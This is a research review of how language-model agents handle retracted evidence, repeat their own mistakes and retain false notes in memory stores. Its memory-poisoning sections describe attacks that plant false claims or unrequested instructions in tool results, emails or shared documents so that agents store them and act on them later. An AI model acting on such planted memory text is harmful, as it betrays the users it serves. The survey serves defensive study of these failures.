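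The models' written reasons suggest that one error is to drop a candidate entirely when only its priority has been withdrawn. In a case that Park and colleagues examined closely, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models stated the fallback rule correctly, then chose X for having "the highest score at 774".

Clearer wording may not be enough to fix this, because models also gave up valid conclusions in logic problems, where there was no candidate to exclude. One of the paper's illustrations has three premises: every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna doesn't affect whether Milo is an animal. On logic problems like this from a set called FOLIO, models gave the right answer in 63.1% of cases before a withdrawal. After a withdrawal that should have left the answer unchanged, they were right in only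 30.9% of cases, or 53.5% with written reasoning.

When a FOLIO conclusion did lose its support, 81.3% of direct answers were correct. The correct answer in these cases was always "Unknown", so a model inclined to answer "Unknown" after any withdrawal would also have scored well. Park and colleagues produced the 500 pairs of test cases from only 24 original problems by renaming, reordering and negating, so the FOLIO figures are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

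Models don't always err in this direction. In a task about where a person had moved, they were right in 64.5% of cases where the answer should have stayed the same and 56.4% of cases where it should have changed. When the models wrote out their reasoning, both figures rose to about 80%.

### What instructions and training change

As a possible remedy, Park and colleagues told five of the models to respond to a retraction by judging from the remaining evidence and keeping the earlier answer if it was still supported. Across four tasks, this instruction raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a general request to answer carefully. The specific instruction raised accuracy most on the candidate task, by 8.6 points, and slightly lowered it on FOLIO. Park and colleagues generated the first answers for the no-instruction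 comparison separately, so differences this small are uncertain.

Further training worked much better, but mostly on the kind of question the models had trained on. After training on 1,000 examples of the candidate task, the five models kept the right answer in 99.4% of cases on average, up from 54.9%. The same training raised accuracy by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on the location task and 2.0 on another set of logic problems. An accounts agent trained on withdrawn priorities might therefore still mishandle a withdrawn summary of supplier terms.

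Park and colleagues also tested whether the models' earlier answers were causing the errors. They blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to either the original evidence or the earlier answer. In the candidate cases where the answer should stay, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points from 51.3%, while blocking the earlier answer raised it by 0.9 points. The earlier answer therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause in these cases, which makes sense because it was correct and the models were moving away from it.

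However, the test can't locate the fault. The withdrawal notice and the repeated question come after the evidence, so their tokens could still pass information from the evidence to the last token. The effects also varied between tasks, and on FOLIO, blocking either part made almost no difference.

### Damage caused by the correction

An agent is also damaged when it gives up a belief that the evidence still supports, and here the correction causes the damage. The accounts agent had the right payment term before the finance department withdrew the summary. If it then drops the term, it may delay the payment, or search again and find another bad document. A control agent that had read only the contract would still have the right term, so the two agents differ only once the correction arrives.

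The damage could be much larger if the finance department withdrew a whole file of supplier terms. An agent that dropped every term in the file would also lose those that contracts independently confirm. To avoid this, it would need provenance records showing which of its beliefs had other support.

Many tests can't detect this kind of damage. *ReviseQA* (2025), by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, presents logic problems that add and remove premises over several turns. But as Park and colleagues point out, the benchmark removes premises only when the conclusion should change, so a model that gives up too much can appear to revise well. *Belief Revision* (2024) found that about 30 models generally struggled to revise their conclusions appropriately, but it tested them by adding premises rather than withdrawing them.

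### Several corrections in a row

Models that have to revise their beliefs repeatedly can both keep using retracted information and drop beliefs that the new evidence doesn't affect. *AGM-Bench* (2026) found both errors when it tested seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios, using the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates for belief revision as the standard. The models usually accepted new information and kept their beliefs consistent, but they changed more than they needed to and often failed to preserve unrelated beliefs.

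For the accounts agent, this would mean still using the 60-day figure from a withdrawn summary while dropping the claim that the contract covers exports. One error doesn't compensate for the other, so a test should count them separately.

Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over several revisions. Both date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models. Written reasoning also helped in Park and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment involved only one retraction.

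Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested a harder kind of correction, in which a claim the agent had ruled out becomes possible again. They gave models a fixed list of hypotheses, which were possible faults in an electrical circuit in one task and rules about triples of numbers in the other. After every turn, they asked which hypotheses still fitted the evidence and checked the reply against the exact answer, computed by a program.

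Suppose a hidden rule for triples of numbers is either that the numbers ascend, that they add up to more than 10, or that the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. The model reads that (3, 8, 1) fits the rule. Only the sum rule is true of this triple, so the model can rule out the other two. It then reads a correction saying that the triple doesn't fit. This rules out the sum rule and makes the other two possible again. A model that had permanently discarded those two couldn't bring them back, just as conditioning can't restore a possibility it has eliminated.

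Qwen3.5-9B failed at such corrections in 60.0% of test cases with number rules and 62.7% with circuits. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed in 98% of cases of each kind. Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any attempt failed, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt fails. For Qwen3.5-9B on number rules, the failure rate per attempt must have been between 20% and 60%.

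Some of these failures probably had little to do with the correction. Qwen3.5-9B also failed in 47.0% of the number-rule cases where the new evidence was redundant and the list should have stayed the same. Isolating the effect of the false evidence would require a control that received the correct label from the start.

Other results suggest that the false evidence did have a lasting effect. Models failed more often when more turns separated the false evidence from its correction. When models were asked to rank all the hypotheses, the ones that the correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. Sometimes a model ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it out of its answer.

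A detailed prompt telling the models to reconsider ruled-out hypotheses after a correction helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate on number rules from 60.0% to 69.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap with the correct list lowered that rate to 8.0%. Training only on the circuit task still lowered it to 34.0%. That is more carry-over between tasks than Park and colleagues generally saw, possibly because both of Xu and colleagues' tasks ask for a list of hypotheses that fit the evidence.

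### The continued influence effect

People also have trouble discarding information after it is retracted. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Sources of the continued influence effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) examines it. In a typical experiment, participants read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire. A later message retracts this explanation, but participants still use it when they answer questions about the fire.

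Walter and Tukachinsky combined the results of many such studies in 2019 and found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without fully erasing it (described in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, 2025). In some experiments about a fictitious person's behaviour, however, participants fully discounted a statement once it had been retracted.

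Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel in language models in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or with an incorrect solution that the model was told to check before writing its own. On four sets of competition maths problems, one incorrect solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 27 to 38 percentage points, GPT-5's by at most about 6 and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4. The sets had only 10 to 21 problems each, so the small losses are uncertain.

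In a further test, the researchers stated in the prompt that the solution was wrong and warned the model against copying it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most benchmarks. They also examined what models took from incorrect solutions in a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Models that had seen an incorrect solution produced trees closer to it, even when the prompt labelled it as wrong.

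Recognising the error didn't always help either. When Nemotron models correctly judged the solution to be wrong, they partly recovered, and sometimes did better than when given no solution. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no solution. Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error. On one set of problems, this raised its accuracy when given an incorrect solution from 17.5% to 40.6%. The original model scored 51.9% when given no incorrect solution. But the trained model also made less use of correct solutions.

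In the human experiments, participants who read about the fire had no reason to doubt the explanation until the later message withdrew it, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models read the incorrect solution with an instruction to check it or a warning that it was wrong. *AGM-Bench* is closer to the human experiments in this respect, because its models received the retained claims as evidence before the retraction. But the human effect is that a retracted claim still influences other conclusions, which can happen even in people who know about the retraction.

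There is good evidence that discredited text can influence language models, but these experiments don't establish that models show the same effect as people. A direct test would give a model the warehouse story, withdraw the explanation, ask indirect questions about the fire, and compare the answers with those of a model that never read the explanation.

A model's susceptibility also depends on the kind of text it reads. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models grading work moved their scores towards earlier scores they were shown, even after being told to disregard them. In another experiment it describes, models acting as judges often ignored an incorrect reference answer.

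### A model's own earlier mistakes

The discredited text in an agent's context often includes the agent's own answers. Models rarely take these back unprompted, even when they have the knowledge to do so. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that three models gave when asked, for example, to name a politician born in New York City. They kept only the answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked separately, for instance about the politician's birthplace. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they took it back in 1.5% to 26% of cases.

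Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activations whether it was treating an answer as correct. The models mostly took back answers that they were internally treating as wrong. Shifting the activations toward "wrong" made them take back more than 70% of their answers. This suggests that the models usually treated a wrong answer as correct while writing it, despite having contrary knowledge, rather than hiding a known error. The study covers ordinary models, not reasoning models, which often revise their answers as they work.

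Mistakes left in the context can also make later steps worse, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) called self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

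The models became less accurate as the history contained more errors. The length of the history doesn't fully explain this, because the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain it either, since a step counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly. Increasing model size didn't remove the effect, even above 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors.

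A history of wrong payment dates could make the accounts agent more likely to make mistakes even on an invoice from a different supplier. But Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers over a long history, so their results don't show how much harm a single false tool result would do.

In this task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning protected Cheng and colleagues' models less, perhaps because they had to check an incorrect solution. Removing older turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason, but this is safe only if the task no longer needs the information in those turns.

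Later studies add to this result, though they don't repeat the experiment. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count when they only had to add 1 at each turn. The paper attributes the difference from Sinha and colleagues' result to their harder task, in which each step required looking up a number of up to two digits and adding it to the total. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes in a conversation can mislead models even on questions they would otherwise answer confidently. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a spatial reasoning question without earlier mistakes correlated only weakly with its accuracy on the same question after two mistakes (0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

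Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on an online shopping task and 48% on household tasks in a text-based simulation. These estimates are rough because the researchers classified the runs by hand, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a bad plan because it can't produce a better one.

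## What happens when the error is written into lasting memory?

Clearing old turns from the context can stop an agent from copying its earlier mistakes, but it doesn't help if the agent has already saved a mistake in its memory store, because the program will put that note into a later context. A false note can therefore mislead an agent long after its source document is gone. The damage is usually reversible, since agents mostly return to normal when researchers remove the false note. But agents rarely delete notes themselves, and the main studies of poisoned memory didn't test what happens when a correction arrives.

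Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a memory system with two operations. After session $t$, an update rule $U$ changes the store $M$ using the record of the session, $\tau_t$. Before the next session, a retrieval rule $R$ fetches the notes $c$ that match the new request $x$:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = R(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

A false note's effect ends only when $U$ changes or deletes it, $R$ stops returning it, or the model reads it and disregards it. The table shows what happens to the false payment term during these operations.

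| Step | What happens to the false term | How a correction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent saves a note giving 60 days | The agent reads the contract but saves nothing about it |
| Summarising | The session summary keeps the figure and drops the document behind it | The agent can't see that the figure came from a faulty file |
| Storing | The note outlasts the session | The finance department deletes the faulty file but not the note |
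| Retrieving | A search of the store returns the note | The store also holds the right term, but the search doesn't return it |
| Using | The agent schedules the payment for day 60 | The agent reads both terms and follows the wrong one |

### How a false claim enters the store

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text becomes a memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. The program may compress a conversation into memory when the conversation reaches a size limit or the session ends. Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what the memory will contain.

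The faulty summary of supplier terms could easily enter lasting memory through the standing instruction or the compression step. By then, the context mixes the user's words with documents and tool results, and prompts that request a summary typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted material. The resulting note looks the same whether the figure came from the contract or the faulty file.

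How often a memory system stores a false claim depends heavily on how selective it is. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an office assistant with five memory systems and four language models. The false content arrived in an email or a calendar invitation, and the systems stored it in about 98% of trials. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite material before saving it, sometimes lost the false content. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Mem0 stored the planted text in 61% of runs, compared with at least 97% for each of the other four systems. But a system that rewrites its inputs can't distinguish false inputs from true ones, so it presumably loses some corrections too.

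Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES, which saves more freely, stored the planted content in 67% of cases, against 34% for OpenClaw. The gap was much wider for invented facts that came without any instruction to remember them, the category closest to the payment summary. HERMES stored 64.5% of these and OpenClaw 8.3%. In many test cases, the text arrived as a block labelled as external data rather than through a real tool call, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

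How often false claims are stored also depends on the model. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, placed false claims about a user in documents that the user then shared with an assistant. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of claims about such things as the user's preferences or beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For claims meant to change how the assistant used its tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 stored fewer claims when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of other companies' assistants, so the rates depend on both the model and the program around it.

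### When the conclusion stays and the evidence goes

An agent can check a note most easily while it can still see what the note was based on. The experiment from *Don't Lose the Thread* described earlier shows this most directly. The agent could save its plan and the facts it had verified as notes, then clear the conversation and continue from those notes alone. Researchers altered both the plan and the facts by hand.

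| When the researchers altered the note | What the agent could still check it against | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Just after planning | The user's request, but no search results yet | The agent followed the altered plan to the end |
| Several steps after verifying a fact | The pages and search results behind the fact | The agent often noticed, though not always |
| After a reset that followed the note | The user's request and its other notes | The agent never recovered |

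The paper explains the first result by saying that the agent had nothing to check the plan against. That isn't quite right, because the agent still had the user's request and could have asked whether the plan would answer it. But this check might not catch the error, because many plans look reasonable. If someone removed "read the contract" from the payment agent's plan, the remaining steps would still seem a sensible way to schedule an invoice. The paper gives no rates for any of the three cases and doesn't state how many runs its "often" and "never" are based on.

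Keeping all the evidence isn't enough either. The same paper follows two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4, through one difficult research question. One agent used memory tools to save each fact as it confirmed it, and answered correctly. The other had no memory tools and kept its whole history. On its fifth turn it identified the wrong company, which led it to the wrong city and then the wrong band. It spent more than thirty turns looking for a song that didn't exist, and gave up on turn 47. Everything it had read was still in its context, but the results of 42 searches had accumulated after the early mistake.

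The researchers chose this question as an illustration. On 150 questions of the same kind, the agent with memory tools answered 30.7% correctly and the agent without them 22.7%. Short notes can therefore help an agent avoid errors, even though they make false information harder to detect. The researchers propose that each saved fact include a pointer to its evidence, so the agent could recheck it after a reset.

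A model can also fail to correct an error when the contrary evidence is in its input. In the trace from *KEEPER* described earlier, one update corrected the agent's location but kept a false claim about a pot that the same observation contradicted, and the location error later returned.

This is partly due to how Choi and colleagues' system rewrites its memory. The model's only information about earlier steps is the previous summary, so if the pot claim appears in five summaries in a row, the last four mentions are copies of the first.

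Copying can't explain why the location error returned, because once a summary gave the right location, the old claim was no longer there to copy. The model must have made a fresh mistake or inferred the wrong location from something else in the summary. A corrected note can therefore become wrong again the next time the model rewrites it.

Choi and colleagues also tried to train the model so that errors in one summary would have less effect on the next. Their training penalised the model whenever the ratio

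$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{change in the new summary}}{\text{change in the previous summary}}$$

rose above 1. If the ratio always stayed below some number smaller than 1, an early error would shrink at every step, much as an error about a changing fact fades in Boyen and Koller's theorem. True information from early steps would fade in the same way, however. The training raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 48.6, but the researchers didn't measure whether false claims disappeared sooner. They also computed the ratio from the model's internal representation of a summary, so the text itself may behave differently.

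### Deleting the false note

If the damage lies in the memory store, deleting the false note should reverse it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that had written their own false notes. They placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent thirty hours there without an assigned task. They reset its context and the island every hour but kept its memory files.

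The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared it with new agents with empty memory files. The experienced agents generally did better. For example, they put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the new agents. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

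Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had a false note in its memory that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief and ran the edited and unedited agents five times each on every task. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Both versions used the same model weights, so the damage must have been in the memory files.

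Deleting notes doesn't generally improve performance. When the researchers deleted another agent's true note about how to produce extra blocks, that agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change. In a third case, an agent without its notes on an effective throwing technique took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the high point, but it got more objects up there in another task, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand. So a higher score alone doesn't prove that the deleted belief was false, because an agent may do better without a note even if the note is true.

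In all these cases the researchers did the deleting. The agents rarely removed anything from their files, though one did overturn a false belief without help. It had recorded as fact that the rock couldn't be placed, then tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Ordinary evidence was enough to correct this note, but the agent got that evidence only because it tried something it had recorded as impossible. An agent that avoids placing blocks because of its notes won't find out that placing works.

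In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) used deletion on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, each with a harmless history, a false addition to memory and a later question that the addition should affect. Across ten models, 62.6% of answers matched the false target when the systems had no defences. Without the false addition, 94.4% were correct.

For answers that had gone wrong, the researchers removed the false record from the retrieved notes and asked the question again.

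| What was false in the memory store | Answers that matched the false target | Of these, answers that became correct after removal |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 45.4% | 95.7% |
| Several records that mislead only in combination | 51.7% | 88.9% |
| A record that matters only in a particular situation | 76.7% | 92.2% |

The false record may not have caused some of the answers that stayed wrong, because models with clean memory also failed to give the correct answer about one time in twenty. But the test covers only the answer to that question. If an agent had already used the false record to write other notes or schedule a payment, removing the record would leave those in place.

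How many notes someone has to delete depends on how they work together. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the answer after removing note $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change after removing notes $i$ and $j$ together. Gao and colleagues calculate

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

If a false conclusion needs both notes, removing either one reverses it. Counting a full reversal of the answer as 1, $\Omega$ is then $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the notes are two copies of the same claim, removing one changes nothing, so $\Omega$ is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The measured average for cases with several records was positive, at 0.18, which suggests that removing one record often undid much of the error. Duplicates would be harder to clean up, because a single remaining copy can preserve the error.

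### Why removing the document isn't enough

Researchers first studied poisoning in document collections that an agent searches but doesn't write to. If the faulty summary of supplier terms is in one of these collections, the agent reads it whenever a search returns it. Once the finance department deletes the file, new searches can't return it, and an agent that starts a new session without notes has no trace of the error.

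Deleting the file does not change a note the agent has already written. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, the later conversations did not include the original document, so the assistant could get the false claim only from its memory. The claim still affected many of those conversations.

The agent may also have copied the planted text into other notes. Yang and colleagues recorded which notes contained the text right after the session in which it arrived, and which picked it up later, for instance when the agent acted on the text and saved a record of doing so. In 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the planted text, depending on the memory system, at least one of the retrieved notes was a later copy. Deleting only the original notes could therefore have left copies of the text in memory.

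### How often a stored claim comes back

Yang and colleagues measured storage, retrieval and use separately over long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They inserted a request that the user hadn't made into one tool result in the first session and left all later results alone. A system might save this request as, for example, a preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address, which would be a false belief about the user. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna when all tasks came from the same field.

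| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Of these, tasks in which the agent acted on it | All later tasks in which the agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

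Apart from Mem0, the systems hardly differed in how often the agent acted on the text once it had retrieved it. Most of the difference between them came from whether the agent retrieved the text at all. Graphiti sometimes stored the text word for word but returned only short facts about how people and things were related, and these didn't include the text. In those cases, an inspection of the store would have found the false claim even though the agent never saw it.

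These rates depend on the wording of the planted text. After the researchers tuned the wording to each memory system, agents acted on the text in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

The topic of the next request matters just as much. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a separate model used to select memories retrieved the false claim at least 90% of the time when a later conversation was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the conversation was unrelated. When the claim was in the context, it affected 42% to 85% of related ordinary conversations and 60% to 89% of related tasks with tools, depending on the model, but at most 17% of unrelated requests. An accounts agent with a false note about one supplier could therefore work without error for weeks, then mishandle that supplier's next invoice.

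The HERMES agent loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. In HERMES, 65% of the stored false entries influenced a later session, compared with 17% in OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the automatic loading. Automatic loading would presumably also help a correction, since the agent would see the corrected note in every session.

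### Fading without correction

Stored errors can lose influence even if nobody corrects them. When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from different fields in series of up to 60 sessions, the planted text affected later tasks less and less often in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, the rate stayed at around 15%. Letta keeps some notes permanently in the context, and the planted text had probably become one of them.

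The researchers then filled the stores with about 50 harmless conversations before the planted text arrived. The text's influence fell in every system, and in Letta it fell to zero. The researchers suggest that the existing memories affected which new information Letta promoted to its permanent notes. In the other systems, the false text was one of many more notes available for retrieval.

This fading is not recovery, because the false text was often still in the store. A low rate per task can also add up to a high risk over a whole run. With a well-filled store, agents using Memora acted on the false text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs.

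In three of the five systems, agents with the planted text also became worse at recalling the harmless conversations. This could be a form of residue, because the error affected answers unrelated to its content.

### Did clean evidence follow?

None of the poisoning studies gave the agent a direct correction after the false claim.

| Study | Where the false text entered | What the agent received afterwards |
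|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document that the user shared | New conversations without the document |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | Up to 59 more tasks with unaltered tool results |
| Gao and colleagues | A user message, a tool result or another agent's message | A question that the false text should affect |
| Dash and colleagues | Outside material that the agent read during a task | A related request in a new session |
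| Torres and colleagues | An email or a calendar invitation | An ordinary request, such as sending an email |

These studies cover only the $n = 0$ case of the gap $\Delta(n)$ from the first section, because no clean evidence about the false claim reached the agent. They show that stored errors can last when nothing contradicts them, but they don't test whether the errors would survive a correction. The unaltered tool results in Yang and colleagues' benchmark don't count as clean evidence, because a correct list of flights gives an agent no reason to doubt a note about invoices.

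In a better test, the agent would save the 60-day term, and researchers would then show it the contract in a new session. They would check whether the agent edited the old note, added a second one, or saved nothing new. They would then compare how it handled the next invoice with how an agent that had only ever read the contract handled it.

Before seeing the false content, each agent in Torres and colleagues' study processed a simulated working week of genuine emails, meetings and calendar entries, and saved what it learned about contacts and deadlines. This didn't protect the agents much. On average, they later acted on the planted content in about 60% of trials.

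One of the study's examples suggests why. A message falsely reports that a colleague has a new email address, and the agent later writes to that address. The agent may still have the old address in its store, but people do change addresses, and the simulated week included genuine changes such as extended deadlines. An agent that always preferred older notes would reject the false address but also miss the extended deadlines.

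A note can also be true when it is written and later become outdated. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Uddin and colleagues, *From Recall to Forgetting*, on assistants that keep relying on outdated memories. If a supplier shortens its payment term from 60 days to 30, the old note will cause the same late payment as a false one, although no input was corrupted. The agent should still treat the two cases differently, because only a false note gives it a reason to recheck last month's payment.

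### Cases in deployed products

False memories are also a problem outside simulations. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which describes how someone can plant recommendations in an assistant's memory, a practice the team calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Dash and colleagues list this report among real-world incidents, along with 2025 reports about Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

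Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their documents by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked documents that had already worked in their main experiment, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary false document would be stored, but the results show that the effect wasn't limited to the test setup. All three models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

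## Can one error reinforce itself?

Suppose the accounts agent reads its false note that a supplier's payment term is 60 days. It schedules an invoice for payment on day 60 and saves a second note that it paid this supplier on 60-day terms. The next search of the memory store returns both notes, so the error seems to have two sources, even though the second note was based on the first.

An error can also reinforce itself when agents read each other's work, or when developers train a model on text containing earlier errors. The clearest evidence comes from memory stores that only grow. In the main experiment, nine of the ten initial records were false, and 173 of 220 runs ended with a mostly false store. Most of the other runs ended with a store mostly free of false records. Studies of groups of agents and of later training show that errors can spread and last, but they give weaker evidence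 that errors reinforce themselves.

### A store that the agent writes for itself

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, built a very simple version of this loop. The store starts with ten records about an invented company, each giving a figure such as 68.91 million. In the false records, one digit is wrong. At each step, the program picks eight records at random, prompts the model for the figure, and adds the answer to the store as a new record. No records are removed, so the store holds 160 after 150 steps. The prompt contains no warning about errors, and the model can't have learned the figure in training because the company doesn't exist.

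Let $f$ be the share of records that are false. The copy function $c(j)$ is the probability that the model gives a false answer when $j$ of the eight retrieved records are false. The researchers measured it by counting answers during the runs. For a store of $n$ records with false share $f$, let $\bar c(f)$ be the average of $c(j)$ over the sets of records that the program might pick. One more record then changes $f$ on average by

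$$\frac{\bar c(f) - f}{n+1}$$

The store gets worse on average if the proportion of false records is higher among the model's new records than among those already stored. If 90% of the stored records are false and the model repeats the falsehood in only 80% of new ones, the proportion of false records slowly falls.

Two runs with the model Gemma-3-27B had very different outcomes. Both started with nine false records out of ten, and in both, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. In one run, the model still gave the true figure at the first step. The store then held two true records, later retrievals contained more true ones, and the model gave the true figure in 148 of the 150 steps. By the end, 7% of the records were false. In the other run, the model repeated the false figure at the first step and never gave the true one, which left 99.4% of the records false.

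### Mostly clean or mostly false

Chen and colleagues ran five models 44 times each from the same starting share of false records. In 39 of the 220 runs, at most 31% of the final records were false, and in 173 runs at least 51% were false. Only eight runs ended in between, compared with about 45 if the outcomes had been evenly spread. They later ran two larger commercial models 20 times each.

| Model | Runs | Runs that ended mostly false |
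|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44 | 68% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44 | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 44 | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 44 | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% |

The researchers had wrongly predicted in writing that the commercial models would end with mostly false beliefs less than half the time. Both models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current systems.

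The loop can develop even when most of the initial records are true. Gemma's store ended mostly false in 10 of the 20 runs that began with one false record out of ten, and in 15 of the 20 that began with five.

Few runs end with a middling share of false records because the model copies more falsehoods when it reads more of them. A true answer makes the next retrieval slightly cleaner, which makes another true answer more likely, and a false answer does the opposite. To check whether this feedback was responsible, Chen and colleagues simulated a writer that gave false answers 30% of the time regardless of what it read. Such a writer should end with about $(9+45)/160$, or 34%, of its records false. In 113 of 300 simulated runs, the final share fell between 35% and 50%, a range that runs with the real models almost never ended in.

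The researchers also replaced each model with its measured copy function and simulated the same loop. On average, the simulated share of runs ending mostly false was within about 5 percentage points of the real share. When they measured the copy function on half of the runs and predicted the other half, the error was 7 to 8 points. When they measured it on only three invented companies, the simulation underestimated the damage by 28 points on average, so measuring the copy function accurately takes a lot of data.

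### The critical value

A simple threshold determines whether a rare falsehood tends to spread. Suppose the store is large and only a small share $f$ of it is false. The eight retrieved records then include one false record with probability of about $8f$. If the model doesn't make up errors of its own, the next record is false with probability of about $8f \times c(1)$. This exceeds $f$ only if

$$c(1) > \tfrac{1}{8}$$

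If a model repeats a lone false record one time in five and otherwise sides with the majority, it writes false records at 1.6 times their current share, so the error grows. If it repeats the record only one time in ten, that factor falls to 0.8 and the error shrinks. The threshold for growth is low because each record gets many chances to influence the model.

This rule also fit the direction of change well when Chen and colleagues moved to real facts. They used 36 places and their capitals, with another real capital as the falsehood. In 353 of 360 runs, the false share rose or fell in line with the threshold. However, they measured the copy rate during the same runs, so this shows that the rate accounts for the direction of a run, but not that anyone could have predicted the direction beforehand.

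The models repeated falsehoods about real places less often than falsehoods about invented companies. When all eight retrieved records gave the same wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and still 41% of the time for those they knew best. For invented companies, the figure was 100%. Tests that use invented facts therefore overstate the danger.

The theory doesn't fully explain what happens when the store starts mostly false. When 90% of the initial records were false, four of the five models wrote false records at a lower rate than the store contained them, so the average change was towards the truth. Yet most of their runs still ended mostly false. Chen and colleagues tried initial stores of 10 to 80 records, and the spread of outcomes hardly changed. This is evidence against early luck as the explanation, because a single answer can tip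 a store of ten records but matters less in a larger one, so larger stores should have produced more similar outcomes.

The invented fact seems to matter a great deal. In the 220 runs, the starting seed, which determined the company and the wrong figure, accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share, while the choice of model accounted for 6%. Some invented facts may be easier for a model to copy wrongly than others, which would also explain why a larger store didn't help. Chen and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why the outcome is usually settled within the first few steps.

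### How false can the store become?

Since nothing leaves the store, its initial true records set a limit on how false it can get. Suppose it starts with $N$ records, of which $F$ are false. The agent then writes $W$ records of its own, and someone adds $R$ verified true ones. Even if every record the agent writes is false, the false share can't exceed

$$f_{\max} = \frac{F + W}{N + W + R}$$

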